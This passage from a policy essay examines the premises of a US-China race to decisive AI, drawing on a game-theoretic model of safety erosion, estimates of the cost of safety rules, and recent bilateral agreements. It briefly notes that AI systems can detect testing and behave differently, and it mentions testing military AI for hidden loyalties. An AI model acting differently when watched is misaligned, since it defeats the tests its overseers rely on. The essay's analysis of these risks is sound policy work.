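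Someone can accept that the two governments differ and still claim that there is no relevant gap between their victories. On this view, the differences all come from how rulers depend on other people, and decisive AI would either end this dependence or escape human control, so the differences would vanish at the moment of victory. The argument works only if both premises are very likely. If there is a decent chance that the winner keeps control of its AI and remains under the control of its institutions, the differences between the governments still matter.

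On present evidence, I expect a fair judge would find a real gap in favour of the United States on killing, imprisonment and correcting mistakes, and a smaller one in the treatment of people abroad. The judge would probably be very unsure how much of that gap would remain after a decisive victory.

Several findings could change that verdict. If the new Congress investigates the administration in 2027 and the administration hands over what Congress asks for, the judge should rate American limits more highly. If the president ignores Congress, or power doesn't pass peacefully to the winner of the 2028 election, the gap is smaller than it looked. The judge should also watch for whether China releases the Uyghur prisoners and admits independent investigators to Xinjiang. Reliable evidence of how either leadership plans to use a lead in AI would be more useful than any index. The comparison would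 matter more if there were progress in controlling highly capable AI, and less if there were evidence that such systems can't be controlled.

A government can also change how bad its own victory would be. The United States could require its military AI to refuse unlawful orders, let Congress and the courts appoint people to test it for hidden loyalties, and give allied governments some of the keys to the largest systems. Each step would make an American victory safer for everyone else but would probably slow the American programme. An advocate whose case for racing rests on American institutions still has a strong reason to support these steps.

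## Whether the rival is racing and what racing buys

However bad a Chinese victory would be, it gives the United States a reason to race only if China would otherwise reach decisive AI first, racing would make that less likely without unacceptable drawbacks, and no other course, such as an agreement, would be better. By late 2026 there was much evidence on each point, and some of it supports the Chinese version of the argument better than the American one.

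### What China is trying to build

Most specialists doubt that AGI is the Chinese government's main goal. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from a Washington security think tank, concludes that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but isn't the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. Chinese scholars give a similar account. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection published by Tsinghua University, Lu Chuanying notes that China's strategy documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI. Lu calls the American path "model-centric" because a few large companies concentrate money and computing power on building ever more capable models. China treats AI more as infrastructure to spread through its economy and government.

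In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University who often meets officials, is more dismissive of the Americans. He compares their hope of a sudden leap to superintelligence to a Daoist's pursuit of immortality, and Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman who keeps getting better at particular jobs. He thinks the leap may never come and expects the American AI boom to end like the dot-com bubble.

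Beijing's treatment of American chips fits these accounts. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, an advanced AI chip, Beijing made Chinese companies seek approval before buying any. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, adds that remarks by the US commerce secretary suggested that Nvidia had sold none. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent attributed a "paucity of orders" to China's efforts to build its own chips. A government that expected the next year or two to decide everything would want its laboratories to have the best chips on sale. Giving up speed now for independence later makes more sense in a long contest.

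In his November 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes China's plan as "fast follow". Under this plan, China would spend about ten years catching up on chips, accept models one or two years behind America's in the meantime, and try to win by putting AI into factories, drones and robots sooner. Alexander argues that a government which believed in superintelligence wouldn't be so relaxed about being a year or two late.

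Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, goes further, concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in light regulation, and that AI development has so far lacked the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. The companies' interest is a reason to check their claims about China, but it doesn't make those claims false.

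There is also evidence that some Chinese companies are pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has said he is aiming for it. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years on cloud computing and AI, and that September its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Alibaba's pledge comes to about $18 billion a year, while Graylin puts the commitments of American technology companies at more than $800 billion a year. In the Brookings conversation, Kyle Chan grants that some Chinese founders talk about AGI but doesn't think it is the overriding goal for most of them.

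China is certainly competing for other things. Di wants the state to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, even at a loss, in what he calls a "land-grabbing" spirit. Qi Haotian writes in the Tsinghua collection that neither country is willing to appear weak in military AI. An American who says "China is racing" would be right if she meant one of these contests, but selling cheap models to Kenya isn't the race that the stakes premise describes.

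An advocate of racing can accept all this and reply that China might reach AGI without making it a national goal. Graylin estimates that the best Chinese models are two or three months behind the best American ones. If the United States stopped, Chinese companies might carry on and reach AGI a little later.

How much later depends on how far they rely on American work. Alexander thinks most advances in one country soon spread to the other or are stolen. If so, an American pause would slow China too, because it would have less to copy. Graylin thinks Americans exaggerate the copying, and points out that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's papers on AI. If he is right, the rival premise is stronger than China's official strategy suggests, though that would be awkward for Graylin, who wants Washington to stop thinking of AI as an arms race.

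### What Chinese writers say about America

The clearest Chinese statements of fear are about weapons. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* analyses 140 Chinese articles on military AI published between 1988 and 2022, mostly by officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. It finds that American success was a main source of the writers' anxiety, and that they wanted to catch up with the United States more than to overtake it.

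One of them, Wang Li of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that the United States was trying to widen its lead over potential opponents. "Being backward means being under the control of others," Wang warned, so China "urgently needs to catch up". Hu Xiaofeng, of the Chinese army's National Defence University, argued in 2016 that China could recover from a late start on tanks or computer networks, but perhaps not on AI. "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up," he wrote, because a war might not leave time to do so.

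These passages contain much of the mirrored argument. Wang says that the rival is racing and that losing would put China under foreign control, and Hu has a version of the stakes premise. But both were writing about military uses of AI, years before ChatGPT, and neither weighed the danger that haste would add. They make a self-interested case for an arms race, which Americans and Russians would have recognized in 1950. They say that an American victory would be bad for China, but not that it would be worse for the world.

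The articles are also a skewed sample, since people who write about military AI tend to believe in it. Even so, they include sceptics such as Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned in 2022 that reforming the army around a vague idea of what AI could do might lead to "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

The timing of this literature suggests that China was reacting to the United States. China's defence community showed little interest in the subject until 2015, just after the Pentagon announced a plan to keep its military advantage through new technology. Interest grew in 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players and the White House published two reports on AI. China's national plan followed in July 2017 and resembled the American documents. A frightened rival would behave like this, but so would an ambitious one that had just noticed an opportunity. Qi thinks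 both motives are present, and says the contest is worse than a security dilemma because each side also wants to use AI to change the balance in its own favour.

More recent Chinese writing on AI safety makes almost the opposite case. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua complains that talk of winning the AI race dominates policy discussions in Washington. Xiao grants that no major power wants to fall behind, but argues that some risks are too large for any country to manage alone. Chinese officials repeatedly say they don't want an AI arms race, but they might say so whatever they intended, since a country that is behind gains if the leader slows down.

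None of these writers makes the full mirrored argument, which grants that a race to AGI would be dangerous but concludes that China should join it because an American victory would be worse for everyone. Some officials may believe this privately. But on the public evidence, the sincere adviser in Beijing is still mostly hypothetical, and critics who say that China does make the same argument are claiming more than they can show.

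### The same premise seen from Beijing

If the adviser in Beijing wanted to argue that the United States is racing and will go on whatever China does, he would have plenty to quote. In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". In September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order only changed terminology, but an analyst in Beijing could understandably read it as a statement of aims.

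Spending is better evidence of a race than slogans are. Chan expects American companies to spend a trillion dollars or more on data centres and computing in 2027, driven by the laboratories' race to reach AGI first. David Edelman, his fellow guest, notes that some of these companies were founded to develop AGI.

The claim that the rival will go on "whatever we do" is also more plausible when Beijing makes it. If China stopped tomorrow, OpenAI would still be competing with Google and Anthropic. The US government could restrain its companies, but only if it wanted to. If Edelman is right that race talk mostly rationalizes American policies after the fact, a Chinese halt would remove the justification but leave the policies in place.

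Washington hasn't acted consistently, though. It let Nvidia sell H200s to China, which a government bent on winning at any cost would hardly have done. Rendall and colleagues take the loosening of chip controls as a sign that Washington had not fully adopted a racing posture. It tightened the controls again in November 2026.

China has a better case for the rival premise than the United States does. A critic who tells Americans that China could make the same argument is, if anything, understating the point. China's leaders don't seem to have concluded that China must race to AGI, perhaps because they doubt the stakes premise. CNAS doubts that premise, arguing that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and might fail.

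### How a race adds danger

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, an early mathematical model of how competition could make AI less safe. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

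A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The number e, for enmity, is how much a team minds losing to a rival. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind at all, and when e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's skill, and let the leader be ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the team behind can still win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Doing so gives it a payoff of about s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. It therefore cuts corners if

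s − Δ > (1 − e)s,

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can be no more careful than Δ/e without losing the race. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5 the chance is 60%, and with an enmity of 0.2 or less the leader can afford to be completely safe.

The formula uses the trailing team's enmity because that team decides whether to cut corners. If the United States leads, the safety of an American victory depends on how bad that victory would seem to China's leaders. The more firmly they believe the mirrored comparison premise, the less care the Americans can take without losing their lead.

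The model also partly supports the case for racing, because a longer lead makes the winner safer, as Aschenbrenner hopes. Doubling Δ from 0.2 to 0.4 with an enmity of 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. But racing helps in this way only if it lengthens the lead, and a rival that speeds up in response may prevent that. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams can also raise the danger and, to their surprise, that better information about who is ahead can too. A team that doesn't know how close the race is has less reason to cut its precautions to the minimum.

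Real precautions don't lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and later writers have tried to say what haste would damage. Rendall and colleagues point out that a race would leave less time for safety research and make joint research between the two countries much harder. Secrecy would also limit public debate about the risks. Time matters more now because AI systems can often tell when developers are testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result, so a quick test may falsely reassure developers.

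A race could also make war more likely. Governments can count missiles and bombers by satellite, but they can't measure AI capability that way, so both sides might think they would win a confrontation. A government that feared a sudden attack might let AI take part in decisions about nuclear weapons. And much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims.

Nobody has measured how much danger this adds. The figures of five and ten percentage points used earlier were invented, and a better estimate would have to separate the effects of a national race from those of the commercial one. American companies are already hurrying to beat one another, so a government push might add less than it first appears to, both to the danger and to America's chance of winning.

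### What safety would cost

Advocates of racing often argue that the United States shouldn't adopt safety rules because China would overtake it. Alexander calculated the cost of the rules that American legislators were considering in 2025. These would require the largest companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if the models could.

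He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do such testing, had annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work, which is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion cost of training a next-generation model. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would raise the cost of testing to about 1% of the training cost, and he added another 1% for the measures campaigners were likely to ask for next.

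Alexander estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, giving it a lead of one to two years. Rules that added 2% to costs would cut the advantage from 10 times to about 9.8 times. If each doubling of the advantage adds the same amount of time to the lead, the rules would shorten it by three to six days. Selling China advanced chips could cut the advantage to about two times, which on the same assumption would shorten the lead by eight to seventeen months. Some of the loudest opponents of safety rules also supported selling the chips, and Alexander reasonably doubts that fear of China explains both positions.

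The rules might even help America stay ahead. California's law requires companies to report how they protect unreleased models from theft. Location tags on chips would make smuggling harder.

But Alexander's figures cover only disclosure and testing. Suppose a test shows that a new model is dangerous and the developer needs three months to fix it. A country with a lead of a year or two would still be ahead after the delay, but a lead of two or three months would be gone. So the figures show that a country can test for danger without losing its lead, but whether it can also fix what it finds depends on how far ahead it is.

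### Whether a lead lasts, and who would spend it

Estimates of the American lead vary widely. Graylin says it shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening chip controls. Edelman says it is "three months, six months, 18 months", depending on whom you ask. The estimates partly measure different things, since a country can be far ahead in computing power and only slightly ahead on tests that compare models. Graylin also relies on the popularity of Chinese models, which depends a lot on their price.

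Past leads have been short. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons, for example, lasted four years. Even a real lead in the laboratory may not reach the military. Graylin says the Pentagon can take more than 12 months to approve a model for classified work, and he cites reports that American planners used a 20-month-old model for operations against Iran. An advocate of racing can answer that the past is a poor guide if AI starts to do most AI research, because the country with more computing power could then keep widening its lead. That is possible, and it would make chip controls even more valuable.

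The American trade-off premise is harder to defend if the lead is long or very short. If the United States is one or two years ahead and its advantage in chips is growing, it would probably win without hurrying, so racing gains it little. If it is only two or three months ahead, hurrying may help more, but the winner would have hardly any time to make its system safe. Racing looks best when the lead is somewhere in between, or when hurrying could turn a short lead into a long one. The premise is weaker for China. A country with a tenth of the computing power has a poor chance of winning a race, and by trying it could force the leader to take fewer precautions.

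A long lead also makes the world safer only if the leader uses some of it to work on safety. American officials usually talk about keeping the lead. After meeting Xi in November, Bessent said that US laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has announced that it wants global AI dominance but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Early in 2025 the administration dismissed most of the federal employees working on AI, some of whom worked on safety.

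There is no reason to doubt that Amodei and Aschenbrenner want to spend a lead on safety. But neither controls the US government, and a leader who has just won a costly race will hear that the rival is catching up. An advocate of racing could strengthen her case by getting the government or the companies to commit in advance to giving up a set number of months of their lead if specified test results occur.

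### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and Biden agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue, and in September, after a summit in Washington, they said what it would involve.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The two governments established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next meeting due by November, and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The United States used the term "super intelligence" in its announcement where China used "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications,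 but the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved before any major military operation. A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

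The two governments also differed widely on AI during the same visit. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Days earlier, Washington had restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

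The two governments have committed themselves to talk, to warn each other about accidents, and to a principle about military decisions. None of the announced terms limits how quickly either side builds more capable systems or how much computing power it uses, and none provides for inspections. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a war, but it would not stop either side from racing.

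A defender of the alternatives premise might say that these talks show how little diplomacy can achieve. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua supports part of this, writing that mistrust and verification problems make openness about strategic weapons hard to achieve soon.

But neither government has publicly offered the other a verified slowdown, so nobody knows how either would reply. Xi risked little by calling for coordination, and a detailed American proposal would test whether he meant it. The alternatives premise is easier to defend in Beijing for as long as Trump dislikes global rules. The adviser in Beijing can cite that dislike as proof that no agreement is available, since he has no control over American policy, but the adviser in Washington can't, because she is advising the government that could change its position.

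Some alternatives don't need a treaty. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans too. Rendall and colleagues propose sharing methods for keeping AI under control for the same reason. A government could do this while adopting the safety rules that impose little burden and protecting its lead in chips. This approach would be slower than racing and much safer than standing aside, and an advocate of racing also has to show that racing is better than this.

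The table sets out the evidence for each premise as an adviser in either capital might see it. The lesser-evil principle is missing because it doesn't depend on this kind of evidence.

| Premise | Seen from Washington | Seen from Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Rival premise | Chinese models are close behind, and some companies want AGI. The government seems more interested in spreading AI through the economy and limits purchases of American chips. | American companies openly pursue AGI, spend far more, and would compete with one another even if China stopped. Washington's chip policy has been inconsistent. |
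| Stakes premise | Officials say that winning AI decides everything. CNAS doubts that AGI would bring dominance automatically, and past leads have been short. | Some military writers feared a gap that China could never close. National policy seems to accept being somewhat behind. |
| Comparison premise | China imprisons Uyghurs on a large scale, and its leaders face no elections they could lose. American limits on rulers have weakened and might not survive victory. | The United States has overthrown and attacked foreign governments. An American victory could be worse for China even if it were better for the world. |
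| Trade-off premise | With a long lead, hurrying buys little. With a short one, it leaves little time for safety. | China has much less computing power, so a sprint would probably fail and could make the leader less careful. |
| Alternatives premise | Xi asks for coordination, but Washington hasn't tested him with a detailed offer. Checking compliance would be hard. | Trump opposes global rules and has tightened chip controls, so a joint slowdown looks unavailable for now. |
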